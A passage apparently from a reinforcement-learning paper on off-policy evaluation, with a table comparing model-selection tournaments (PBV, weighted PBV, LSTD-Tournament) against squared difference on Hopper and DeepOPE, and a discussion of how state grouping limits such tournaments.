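The table gives mean absolute errors in the estimated policy value with 3,200 held-out transitions. The Hopper errors are in units of return. DeepOPE is a benchmark with four simulated robots, and its errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies' values.

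| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared difference | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The tournaments clearly did better than the squared difference, and PBV did best on the ordinary Hopper logs, where the true simulator was one of the candidates. In DeepOPE, the candidates were 60 neural networks trained by FQE for each policy. All the tournaments performed about equally well there, but their average error of 0.6 of the whole range is too large for most decisions. In separate tests where about a tenth of the logged trajectories came from the target policy, weighted PBV had the lowest average error.

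A tournament can also compare Q-functions from different representations, because each is a function of the original state. But if all candidates use the same grouping, it cannot detect differences between states that are grouped together. In example A, the grouped Q-function would then get a perfect score of zero, for the same reason that grouped ratios could not correct it. If the true Q-function on the original states is added as a second candidate, the grouped one scores 0.16 over the first decisions and loses. To test a grouping, an evaluator therefore has to keep the original states in the held-out data and include at least one candidate that distinguishes them.
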